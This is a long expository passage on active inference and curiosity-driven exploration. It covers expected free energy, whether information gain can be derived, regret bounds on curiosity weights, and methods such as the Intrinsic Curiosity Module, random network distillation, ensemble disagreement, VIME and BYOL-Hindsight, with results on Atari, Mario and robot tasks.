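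The simulated agents had a similar problem. When they encountered obstacles more often than the goal, they learned to prefer obstacles, as Sajid and others acknowledge. People grow fond of some things through familiarity, but they can also dislike a food after one bite, and nobody needs repeated exposure to pain to want to avoid it. The rule also brings back the dark room problem, because an agent that learned its preferences in a dark room would observe darkness more often than anything else and so come to prefer it.

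*A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (Klein, 2021) builds on a claim by the philosopher David Lewis that explains why this approach struggles: "any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief. Two people can agree about exactly what will happen and still want different things. But if an agent learns its preferences from the same evidence and by the same rule as its forecasts, the two will tend to converge, so the agent in the village will both expect spaghetti and want it.

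Junker and colleagues suggest that designers could give the agent a different rule for learning preferences, perhaps one taken from reinforcement learning, so that it learns from how good an outcome was and not just how often it occurred. The mathematics of active inference allows this, but the agent would need a signal that represents how good the spaghetti is, and a theory based only on prediction was supposed to make such signals unnecessary.

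### Turning rewards into preferences

Active inference has a standard answer to the question of what happens to rewards. Seth and colleagues say that modellers can reconstrue goals and rewards as prior expectations, and that the resulting models make detailed predictions about how agents learn from reinforcement. If r(o) is the reward for an observation o, and the number of possible observations is finite, the conversion takes one line:

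ln p*(o) = r(o) − ln Z, where Z = Σ exp r(o)

Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the rewards, and dividing by it makes the preferred probabilities add up to one. Suppose a thirsty agent gets a reward of 2 for finding water in a mug and 0 for finding the mug empty. Then Z is e² + 1, or 8.39, and ln Z is 2.13. The agent's prior preferences therefore give a probability of 0.88 to finding water and 0.12 to finding the mug empty.

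An agent that minimises expected surprisal under these preferences will make the same choices as one that maximises expected reward. A plan's expected surprisal is the average of −ln p*(o) over its forecast outcomes, and for every plan this equals 2.13 minus the expected reward. A plan with a 50% chance of water has an expected reward of 1 and an expected surprisal of 1.13. A plan with a 90% chance has an expected reward of 1.8 and an expected surprisal of 0.33.

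The translation has more substance when the agent also values information, because it puts reward and information gain on the same scale. Suppose one plan has 0.5 more expected reward than another, but the other yields 0.69 more information gain. An agent that minimises expected free energy will favour the more informative plan. Doubling all the rewards raises the difference in expected reward to 1, so the agent will then favour the more rewarding plan, whereas an agent that cared only about expected reward would not change its ranking. Researchers could therefore test whether people trade reward against information as the formula implies, provided they first fix how much reward counts as one unit.

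But the translation doesn't explain why water is rewarding. If an agent got the reward of 2 for an empty mug, the same equation would produce a prior preference of 0.88 for that outcome. The equation also works in reverse, since anyone can take the logarithm of a preferred probability and call it a reward. It therefore gives no more reason to think desires are really predictions than to think these predictions are really desires.

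## Whether curiosity follows from minimising error or has to be added

Turning rewards into preferences doesn't explain why an agent explores when nothing it prefers is at stake. Expected free energy provides a reason by subtracting information gain from a measure of how poorly a plan's expected outcomes match the agent's preferences. Seth and other supporters of active inference have claimed that this information term follows from the aim of minimising error, which would mean curiosity needs no separate explanation. But some active inference researchers have concluded that the term is present only because modellers added it.

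### Three options

Suppose an agent can do one of three things. It can sit in a dark room, where it is certain to see darkness. It can toss a fair coin with sides marked A and B. Or it can press a button on a machine that displays A or B. One kind of machine displays A 90% of the time and another kind displays A 10% of the time, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to have either. In bits, using logarithms to base 2, the options score as follows:

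| | Dark room | Fair coin | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Expected free energy, no preferences | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Expected free energy, darkness preferred | 0.32 | 3.32 | 2.79 |

At first the agent gives A an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the machine is as unpredictable as the coin and each press has an expected surprise of 1 bit. If the agent knew which kind of machine it had, the expected surprise would be 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the information gain.

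An agent that minimises surprise chooses the dark room, even after it has fully learned how the machine works, because each press would still produce 0.47 bits of surprise and the room produces none. An agent that seeks surprise has no preference between the machine and the coin at first, but comes to prefer the coin as it learns how the machine works.

An agent that minimises expected free energy chooses the machine if it has no preference between darkness, A and B. Each outcome then has a preferred probability of one third and a surprisal of 1.58 bits, and only the machine offers any information. The agent's interest fades as it learns. The second press is expected to give 0.21 bits of information, and all the presses together can't be expected to give more than 1 bit, the agent's initial uncertainty about the machine. If the agent gives darkness a preferred probability of 0.8, and A and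 B 0.1 each, it stays in the dark room. If A and B share the remaining probability equally, the machine stops being the best choice once the preferred probability of darkness passes about 0.42.

Seth and colleagues argued that an agent must be curious now to avoid surprise later. Whether this is true depends on what the agent can do with its knowledge. Suppose it knows that it will have to press the button once tomorrow. If it stays in the dark room today, it expects 1 bit of surprise in total. If it practises today, it expects 1 bit today and 0.68 bits tomorrow. Practising would increase the expected total even if the agent had to press the button a hundred times tomorrow, because an extra press always adds at least 0.47 bits.

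Learning can reduce total surprise when it changes what the agent does next. Suppose an agent must leave through one of two doors, one leading to a quiet room and the other to a hundred coin tosses, and a sign shows which is which. Reading the sign brings 1 bit of surprise and lets the agent choose the quiet room. An agent that doesn't read it should expect about 51 bits, because it has an even chance of facing the coin tosses. An agent that wants low surprise over the long run therefore has a reason to find out which places are quiet, but no reason to study the coin tosses.

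### Extending free energy into the future

The usual argument for expected free energy starts from the free energy principle. If agents minimise free energy, they must expect to choose plans that will keep it low, since an agent that expected otherwise would choose other plans and fail to minimise it. Supporters take expected free energy to be the right forecast of a plan's future free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that there is more than one way to extend free energy into the future. They think that a natural extension should keep two properties of the original. It should compare the agent's beliefs after an observation with its generative model, and it should never be lower than surprise. They propose a quantity with both properties, the free energy of the future:

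FEF = Σ q(o, s | plan) ln [q(s | o, plan) / p*(o, s)]

Expected free energy differs only in the top half of the fraction, where it has the agent's forecast of the state before the observation, q(s | plan), instead of its belief afterwards. The two quantities are related by

expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term doesn't come from the mathematics of inference but is "present by construction".

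Ordinary free energy penalises changes of belief. It is the sum of inaccuracy, which measures how poorly the agent's beliefs explain an observation, and complexity, which measures how far those beliefs have moved from where they started. When the person in the draughty room updated their belief about the window, their free energy fell only because inaccuracy dropped by more (0.88 natural units) than complexity rose (0.51). When the agent averages over future observations, the complexity term becomes the information gain, which still adds to free energy.

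Millidge and colleagues infer that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible. That inference depends on how the modeller builds preferences into p*(o, s). Under the construction that gives expected free energy its information term, the complexity cancels against part of the inaccuracy, leaving only the expected cost. An agent without preferences would then score the dark room, the coin and the machine at 1.58 bits each and be indifferent among them. If the modeller instead gives each outcome the same preferred probability in every state, nothing cancels and the machine scores worst, at 2.11 bits. Neither construction gives the agent a reason to choose the machine.

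Expected free energy also lacks the second property, which is being an upper limit on surprise. When the agent's beliefs are accurate, it is never higher than the expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences. For the machine, this surprise is 1.58 bits and the expected free energy is 1.05 bits. An agent can therefore lower its expected free energy by finding more information, without reducing its surprise. This removes the original reason for minimising free energy.

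These results count against Seth and colleagues' claim that the information term arises naturally. Three of the four people who made that claim also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* The results don't show that expected free energy is a bad way to choose plans. Millidge and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with discrete time steps, and they allow that a deeper justification might exist in continuous time.

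### Attempts to derive the information term

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) describes as more principled. This quantity measures how far the agent's unbiased forecast diverges from a version of its model biased towards the outcomes it prefers. Once an observation arrives, it becomes ordinary free energy, so the same quantity can govern perception and planning. It contains the same information term as expected free energy.

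However, the new quantity also rewards randomness that the agent can't learn to predict. When the agent's beliefs are exact, the reward for randomness and the reward for information add up to the entropy of the forecast outcomes. The whole score then equals the risk, the quantity Schwartenbeck and colleagues used in 2013, and has the same weakness. Millidge and colleagues count the attraction to uncertain outcomes as an extra exploratory term, but it would lead an agent without preferences to choose the coin over the machine once the agent had learned how the machine works.

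In another approach, which Kiefer (2025) describes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, expected free energy serves as a prior over plans. The agent starts out expecting to follow plans with low expected free energy, then minimises ordinary free energy with this expectation built in. Some theorists combine the two steps in a single quantity, the generalised free energy, which is the average expected free energy of the agent's plans minus the entropy of its distribution over them.

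These schemes are consistent, but they include expected free energy from the start, so they assume the information term instead of deriving it. An agent that started out expecting to avoid information could minimise ordinary free energy in the same way. Other theorists derive expected free energy from the physics of systems that settle into a steady state. Millidge and colleagues reply that this derivation starts from another quantity, the Gibbs free energy, which would need its own justification.

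They suspect that a proper derivation would have to link successive moments and include how agents learn. The formula they examine leaves out those links and scores each future moment separately. Seth and colleagues described the information terms as "Bayes-optimal mediators" between short-term and long-term error, but a score that ignores how learning now affects later choices can't be optimal in general. An agent that planned with those links in place could value information because it would help with later choices, like the agent that reads the sign before choosing a door. Its curiosity would then follow from its other aims, which could as easily include getting food as avoiding surprise.

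### How much weight to give information

If modellers have to add information gain, they also have to decide how much weight to give it. Two papers from 2026 examine this choice by studying regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that acted optimally from the start. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than time, but an agent whose regret grows in proportion to time never stops making mistakes that lose reward.

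Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses a query, such as where to take a sensor reading, and receives a noisy answer. It chooses the query with the highest value of

β × information gain − expected penalty

Here β is the weight on curiosity, and the penalty estimates how far the answer falls short of the best one. Li and colleagues prove that the agent learns the truth and has bounded regret if β is large enough. At every step, at least one query must satisfy

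β ≥ expected penalty / information gain

In the result about learning, the agent starts with finite uncertainty H₀ about which hypothesis is true. Let A be the smallest amount, averaged over the wrong hypotheses, by which they overestimate the penalty. Over T steps, the average probability the agent gives to wrong hypotheses is at most βH₀/(AT), where β is the largest weight it has used. With two equally likely hypotheses, H₀ is 0.69 nats. If β is 2 and A is 0.5, the bound falls to 1% after about 280 steps.

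The regret bound applies when the unknown function is smooth, so the agent can learn about nearby points from an answer at one point. The bound has three parts. The first is β times ρ, where ρ is the most information that T queries could yield. The second grows with the square root of T × ρ, apart from a slowly growing factor. The third adds up the errors in the agent's estimate of the penalty.

Li and colleagues' simulations show the same trade-off. Agents with too little curiosity failed to settle on the true one of six hypotheses. Agents monitoring chemical plumes needed a larger β when the sensor readings revealed less about what they were estimating, but too large a β made their estimates worse. In a simulated power grid, regret levelled off only if β was large enough, and raising β further increased the regret that built up before it levelled off. The results are averages over just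 five runs, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

Kandemir and Çelikok reach a less encouraging conclusion about agents that move between states and learn the probability of each transition by counting. These agents add an information bonus to each action's estimated value. For an agent to keep trying the best action despite early bad luck, the bonus must be at least as large as the likely error in the estimate. After N tries, that error shrinks as 1/√N, but the information from one more try shrinks faster, as 1/N.

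As a coin is tossed repeatedly, the information gained from each new toss shrinks faster than the error in the estimated chance of heads. After N tosses, the typical error is about 0.5/√N, and one more toss yields about 1/(2N) of information. After 100 tosses these are 0.05 and 0.005, so the information needs a weight of 10 to match the error. After 10,000 tosses they are 0.005 and 0.00005, so the weight has to be 100.

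Now suppose a safe lever always pays 0.5, while a risky lever pays 1 with a probability of 0.55 and otherwise pays nothing. After 100 tries, the risky lever has paid out only 45 times. Luck this bad happens about 3% of the time. If information has a weight of 1, the risky lever's score is 0.45 + 0.005 = 0.455, so the agent switches to the safe lever. It then gets no more evidence about the risky lever and never switches back, losing an average of 0.05 per turn.

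A larger fixed weight only delays this problem. Kandemir and Çelikok show that for any fixed weight there is an environment with four states and two actions in which, with probability at least 1/24, the agent plays the best action only a limited number of times. For regret to grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, the weight must grow at least about that fast. This is a worst-case result, since the difficult environment depends on the weight, and many curious agents will never meet one like it. An agent that chooses at random but favours better actions avoids getting stuck. But if its randomness never decreases, it keeps choosing worse actions at a steady rate, so its regret still grows in proportion to time.

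Using the square root of the information gain as the bonus fixes the problem. If two sets of beliefs diverge by D nats, their forecasts of a payoff between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.005 therefore allows a difference of up to 0.05, which is the typical error when estimating a fair coin's probability of heads from 100 tosses. A bonus of √0.005, or about 0.07, would raise the risky lever's score to 0.52, and the agent would try it again. Kandemir and Çelikok's full bonus multiplies the square root by the range of possible values and by a factor that depends on the required confidence.

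With this repair, regret grows roughly as the square root of time, provided the agent's way of grouping states loses nothing that matters. For a fixed goal, this guarantee is no better than the one an agent could get by counting its visits. Rewarding information has an advantage over some standard methods when an adversary chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data. Those methods allow only for errors in estimating the value of a goal chosen in advance, so an adversary can choose a goal that exploits the remaining errors. The square-root bonus covers every possible goal. Curiosity then serves to prepare the agent for goals it doesn't have yet, although some older methods also cover every goal.

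Expected free energy also rewards information about the agent's current state, which leads to a different failure. If the agent can see its state directly, the information it expects from looking equals its uncertainty about which state it will end up in. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that such an agent can keep choosing a worse action because its results are more random, even if the agent already knows exactly how its environment works. The fair coin would cause the same failure, a version of the noisy TV problem, if the agent treated the side it landed on as a hidden state, because every toss would then offer 1 bit of information.

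These proofs warrant some caution. The paper is a preprint, and Kandemir and Çelikok disclose that AI systems found the counterexamples behind their lower bounds on regret, though they say they checked the work repeatedly. However, the central claim about fixed weights agrees with a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng, who showed that bonuses shrinking faster than 1/√N can fail.

### Whether the required weight must grow

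Li and colleagues' guarantee is compatible with the result about fixed weights, because it gives a sufficient condition for good performance, while Kandemir and Çelikok show that a fixed weight is insufficient in some environments. Li and colleagues' agent can also make any query at any time, whereas Kandemir and Çelikok's may have to pass through several states before it can learn about a particular one. But the same mismatch arises in both settings. For Li and colleagues' smooth functions, the information from a query falls with the square of the agent's uncertainty, while the bonus the agent needs falls only in proportion to that uncertainty.

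Information gain falls as the agent learns, so Li and colleagues' weight, β, has to rise unless the expected penalty falls too. Noise often keeps the expected penalty above zero. In one of their tests, the penalty is the distance between a noisy answer and the best possible value. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the expected penalty can't be lower than about 0.04.

Suppose the expected penalty is always at least c. When the condition holds, each chosen query must yield at least c/β of information. Over T steps this adds up to at least cT/β, which can't exceed ρ, the most information that T queries could yield. The largest weight must therefore satisfy

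β ≥ cT / ρ

For the smoothest functions modellers commonly assume, ρ grows much more slowly than T, so β has to grow without limit. The regret guarantee then becomes much weaker, because its first part, β × ρ, is at least cT. With c = 0.04, the bound can't rule out an average loss of 0.04 per step. A fixed weight can satisfy the condition forever only if the average expected penalty falls towards zero.

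Li and colleagues advise designers to start with a large β and reduce it as the agent becomes more confident. This can conflict with their suggestion to increase β when the expected information gain is small, since that is often when the agent is confident. Their condition supports a reduction only if the penalty falls faster than the information gain, and they leave the best schedule open.

Minimising error doesn't determine how much weight an agent gives to curiosity relative to its preferences, since a modeller can change that weight by rescaling the preferences. If curiosity works well only when its weight is adjusted to the task, a theory of motivation has to explain what adjusts it.

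### Rival unifying principles

Some theorists start instead from the idea that agents seek variety. Kiefer argues that active inference and two of its rivals are versions of one principle, constrained entropy maximisation. On this view, agents keep as many possibilities open as their constraints allow.

One rival is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Suppose a room has four buttons and each reliably plays a different note. An agent in the room has 2 bits of empowerment, because it can produce any of four outcomes. If every button plays a random note, the agent has none, because its choice doesn't affect which note plays. It also has none in a dark room where nothing it does changes what it senses. So empowerment gives an agent a reason to leave the dark room without attracting it to random noise, but no reason to study a machine it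 can't control.

Under the other rival, the maximum occupancy principle, agents try to follow as many different paths through actions and states as they can. Its proponents say that reward serves exploration, which reverses the usual view. On their account, food is valuable because an agent that starves can no longer do anything. If the agent counts variety in states as well as in actions, it will prefer the fair coin to a machine it understands, because the coin is more random. Kiefer notes that the original experiments counted only variety in actions by default. Such an agent might stay in the dark room if it had enough to eat and could move about as freely there as anywhere else.

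Kiefer's main objection to the maximum occupancy principle is that an agent that simply maximises entropy should seek death. The principle treats death as a state with no variety, but physically an organism's death increases entropy, as its body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings. A supporter can answer that only variety in the agent's own actions and states counts. Kiefer would reply that this is already a constraint, because it assumes a boundary between the agent and the world that the agent has to maintain.

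Kiefer's link between empowerment and active inference is partly convincing. Without preferences, minimising expected free energy means maximising the information that observations carry about states, and empowerment similarly maximises the information that observations carry about actions. But Kiefer's more detailed derivation writes the information about actions as the entropy of the agent's plans minus the entropy of its observations given those plans, when it should start from the overall entropy of the observations. In a dark room with four equally likely movements that change nothing, Kiefer's formula gives 2 bits of empowerment, but the true value is zero.

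Kiefer also tries to reconcile seeking surprise with minimising it. He suggests that over the longest timescales all agents maximise entropy, because they contribute to the universe's movement towards equilibrium. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why an agent would leave the dark room, since it would apply equally to an agent that stayed.

Kiefer concludes that exploration is at least as fundamental as the pursuit of useful outcomes, not merely a means to them. This makes curiosity basic instead of deriving it from error. The constraints on entropy maximisation then have to explain the rest of what an agent wants. A male funnel-web spider that goes looking for a mate and one that stays in his den could both be maximising entropy under different constraints, so the principle alone doesn't explain why the first spider goes.

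## Learning agents rewarded for prediction error

Engineers can make an agent explore by rewarding it for its prediction errors, as Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. They don't have to settle whether curiosity follows from minimising error to do this. Such an agent has a reason to leave a dark room, because its reward falls to zero once it can predict the darkness.

### How an agent earns reward by being wrong

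The agent has two parts, which learn at the same time. Its model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and its policy chooses the actions. After each action, the policy receives an intrinsic reward equal to the model's squared error:

reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

An observation is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the formula adds up the squared differences between the predicted and observed numbers. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 and 0.5, and the agent observes 0.6 and 0.2. The reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Training then moves the model's predictions closer to what happened. If the model predicts 0.5 and 0.3 next time, the same action with the same result earns a reward of only 0.02, so the agent can get more reward from actions whose results the model still predicts badly.

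If the model's predictions are Gaussian with a fixed variance, squared error increases with surprise. The policy is therefore trained to increase the same quantity that the model is trained to reduce.

Designers often add a reward for prediction error to the reward for the task itself, which helps most when task rewards are rare. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, an agent moving at random may never get out and so never receive a reward to learn from. Rewarding prediction error gives it something to learn from at every step.

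### Predicting features instead of pixels

Errors in predicting an image can come from details that don't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error, and therefore its reward, stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it.

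Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, predicts a short summary of the image instead of its pixels. It uses two neural networks. An inverse model takes the agent's view before and after an action and infers which action the agent took. Each view consists of four small frames with 7,056 pixels in all, which the model condenses into 288 numbers called features. When the agent turns left, the walls appear to move right, so the features have to capture the position of the walls but not the leaves, which don't help identify the action. A forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the agent's reward.

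Pathak and colleagues also wanted the features to cover things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. The inverse model doesn't guarantee this, because another vehicle's movement may reveal little about the agent's last action.

"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested its curiosity module in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, with a single reward at the goal, and in Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. In the maze, curious agents needed far fewer interactions to reach the goal than agents without curiosity. In Mario, where jumping over a tall pipe can mean choosing the same action 12 times in a row, a curious agent crossed a significant portion of the first level. What it learned there also helped it explore later levels faster.

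### Playing games without seeing the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two mazes. The researchers used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

The researchers also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the game's designers want. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent that gets one point for every moment it stays alive can score highly without any curiosity. For the curious agents in this study, dying only sent them back to the start of the game. They still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so it earned them little reward.

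Agents that used features from an inverse model scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Agents that used features from a network with random, untrained weights did so in 70%. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Beating a random agent takes little skill, so these figures show only that curiosity often leads to some useful play. The agent did more impressively in Mario, where, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, it discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

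In Breakout, an agent that never sees the score might still raise it. As the ball destroys more bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. If it runs out of lives, the bricks return to their familiar starting pattern. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games so that players keep meeting new things as they progress. The agents' success is therefore partly due to the games' designers.

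In other games, seeking novelty did not lead to success. Curious agents did worse than random ones in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In ordinary Pong, the curious agent learned to keep the ball in play instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, their rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

### The noisy television

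Because of the noisy TV problem, an agent rewarded for error can get stuck watching something random, such as a television showing static.

Burda and colleagues didn't see this happen in their games, so they tested for it in a nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

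Features from an inverse model didn't prevent this. They can omit leaves moving in a breeze because the agent doesn't move them. But when the agent changes the TV channel, the new picture is evidence of what it did, so the features are likely to capture the picture.

Later that year, the same problem appeared in a game with no added television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores connected rooms full of traps and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The game sometimes ignored the agent's choice and repeated its previous action ("sticky" actions). An agent rewarded for error in predicting what came next went back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so it kept earning a reward for trying. It scored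 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues addressed this problem by changing what the agent predicts. In their method, random network distillation, a target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation, and its error is the agent's reward.

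The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, so there is nothing random to predict. If the agent has often seen a room, the predictor will have learned the target's output for it, so the error and the reward will be small. In a new room, both are large. The agent no longer has to predict whether it will cross a boundary, because the predictor receives the resulting observation before it makes its prediction.

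The researchers compared this method with a similar agent that predicted its next observation and with an agent that received only the game score. Average final scores on six games with rare rewards were:

| Game | Random network distillation | Predicting the next observation | No curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
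| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Both kinds of curiosity helped in Venture, and neither made much difference in the other three games. Even without the game score, agents using random network distillation consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21.

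This kind of curiosity doesn't lead agents to plan far ahead. To finish the level, the player must save two of the four keys for the last two doors rather than use them on doors that are easier to find. The agents rarely did so, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the points they would have lost. Once they had collected all the points they knew how to get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed interesting because they were rare in the agents' experience.

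The method also works more like a count of how often the agent has seen similar things than a measure of its overall error about the world. An agent could get no reward in a familiar room without knowing what a lever there does, because the predictor only has to recognise what the agent sees.

A later paper, *Self-supervised network distillation*, reports that the random network needs careful initialisation and that the reward fades as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method by drawing the target outputs from a normal distribution, which allows a more exact analysis of how the reward shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, although a network may well give similar states similar distributions.

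### Disagreement among models

Another solution is to reward the agent for disagreement among several models that predict what happens next, rather than for their error. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five such models at once, each with different random starting weights and different samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of the models' predictions.

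Suppose the agent tosses a coin and observes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At first the models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which have a variance of 0.08. After many tosses they all predict the average, 0.5, so the variance is zero. An agent rewarded for squared error would still receive a reward of 0.25 for every toss.

The researchers first checked this with images of handwritten digits. After a 0, the next image was always another 0, but after a 1 it was a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for error stayed higher for the random transitions than for the predictable ones, while the reward for disagreement fell almost to zero for both. Agents rewarded for disagreement also outperformed agents rewarded for error in a maze with a television, though the two did about equally well when the television was absent.

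The researchers also tested the disagreement reward on a real robot arm with three objects on a table in front of it. After 700 training interactions, the robot touched objects it had never seen before in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy rewarded for prediction error. However, the two trained robots also differed in how they learned. The disagreement reward doesn't depend on what happens next, so the researchers could calculate directly how to change the policy to increase it, while the robot rewarded for prediction error had to learn by trial and error. In a simulation where both agents were rewarded for disagreement, the one trained by direct calculation learned about ten times faster, so the training method may account for much of the robot's advantage.

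*URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn without task rewards, lists random network distillation as vulnerable to noisy televisions and disagreement between models as safe from them. But disagreement is safe only once the models have seen enough of the noise to all predict its average.

### Subtracting the noise

An agent can also estimate how much of its error is irreducible and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a network that predicts both the next observation and the variance around that prediction. The reward is

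reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

where η sets how much the predicted noise counts. With η = 1, a coin that the agent has studied thoroughly earns an average of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

In simple grid mazes, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error then visited far fewer places, while agents that subtracted the noise from the error were almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, the added action replaced the next frame with random pictures. The agents that subtracted noise did better than agents using pixel error, inverse-model features or random network distillation. A stream of new pictures can attract an agent that uses random network distillation because each picture is unfamiliar, even though the agent can learn nothing useful from it.

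In these two games, however, the researchers set η to 2. The well-studied coin would then earn −0.25 per toss, so the agents had a reason to avoid noise rather than just ignore it, which may have contributed to their success. When the games had no random pictures, random network distillation and inverse-model features still did better.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a natural trap for agents rewarded for prediction error in Bank Heist, a game in which the player drives a getaway car around a maze. Leaving and re-entering the maze moves the banks to random places, and dynamite explodes at times that are hard to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite. This happened to earn a high score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the agent explored less and less of the maze. An agent that subtracted the noise from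 this reward covered more of the maze but scored lower, so a high score is not always evidence of good exploration.

The subtraction works only if the agent estimates the noise correctly, which is hardest in unfamiliar places. If the error is 0.2 but the network wrongly predicts a variance of 0.3, an agent with η = 1 receives a reward of −0.1 for visiting somewhere it could have learned from.

### Rewarding changes of belief

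Rewarding information gain deals with noise more directly, since an agent learns nothing from tossing a coin it knows is fair. *VIME* (2016) rewards an agent for how much each observation changes its beliefs about how the world works. The agent's model of the world is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The intrinsic reward is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the observation.

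The agent receives the reward for information gain after making an observation, whereas expected free energy includes a forecast of that gain. Calculating the gain exactly is too difficult for a large network, so *VIME* approximates it. The paper reports that the method explored significantly better than simpler strategies on a range of simulated movement tasks.

*Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) repeated the comparison on three tasks. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their behaviour rarely reached the goal, and *VIME* did much better. With the same reward formula, a more accurate representation of the network's uncertainty improved exploration further on all three tasks. How well an agent explores therefore depends on how well it can estimate its own uncertainty.

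### Learning the features and explaining outcomes in hindsight

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) returns to a plain reward for prediction error but lets the features improve as the agent learns. The agent predicts the features that a slowly changing copy of its own feature network will compute from future observations. These targets are nearly random at first. Learning to predict them improves the agent's features, and the copy gradually takes on the improvements. The same prediction error trains the features and the predictive model and serves as the policy's reward.

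Guo and colleagues tested BYOL-Explore on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, where the agent had to handle objects in the right order to reach an apple. Leading agents had earned no reward on any of them without human demonstrations. BYOL-Explore reached human-level performance on most of the tasks, using one model and one policy for all eight. On ten Atari games in which exploration is difficult, its average score was close to human level, with each game's score capped at the human level. In all these tests, the agent received task rewards as well as curiosity rewards.

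Fixing the target network at its random starting weights made the agent much worse on the Atari games, while predicting one step ahead instead of eight made it slightly better. Feature quality therefore mattered more here than how far ahead the agent predicted.

BYOL-Explore is still vulnerable to noise. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by measuring how well the agent can explain an outcome after seeing it. Suppose someone bets on a hidden die landing on six and loses. They couldn't have predicted the loss, but if they know the rules, they can infer that the die landed on another number. That fully explains why they lost, so betting again would teach them nothing about the game.

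The BYOL-Hindsight agent has a network that takes each outcome as input and summarises what was unpredictable about it. The agent then tries to reconstruct the outcome from its starting state, its action and this summary. If it fails, it still has something to learn, and it receives the reconstruction error as a reward.

The network could put the whole outcome in the summary, which would make reconstruction easy even if the agent had learned nothing. To prevent this, the reward includes a second term that grows when the summary depends on the agent's state or action. Suppose one drawer always contains a spoon and another always contains a fork. If the summary contained the word "spoon", it would depend on which drawer the agent had opened, so the agent would still earn a reward until its model learned what each drawer contained. The result of a fair coin toss doesn't depend on who tosses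 the coin or where, so the summary can include it without earning the agent a reward.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this in a grid world with several kinds of noise, including noise caused by the agent's own actions. They also report improvements over BYOL-Explore in difficult Atari games with sticky actions, including the best results at the time for exploring Montezuma's Revenge under those conditions. Without sticky actions, the new agent performed no worse than BYOL-Explore. Their method needs only one extra component, whereas disagreement requires several models, which take a lot of computation to train and can settle on the same predictions too early.

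### A robot that learns to follow commands

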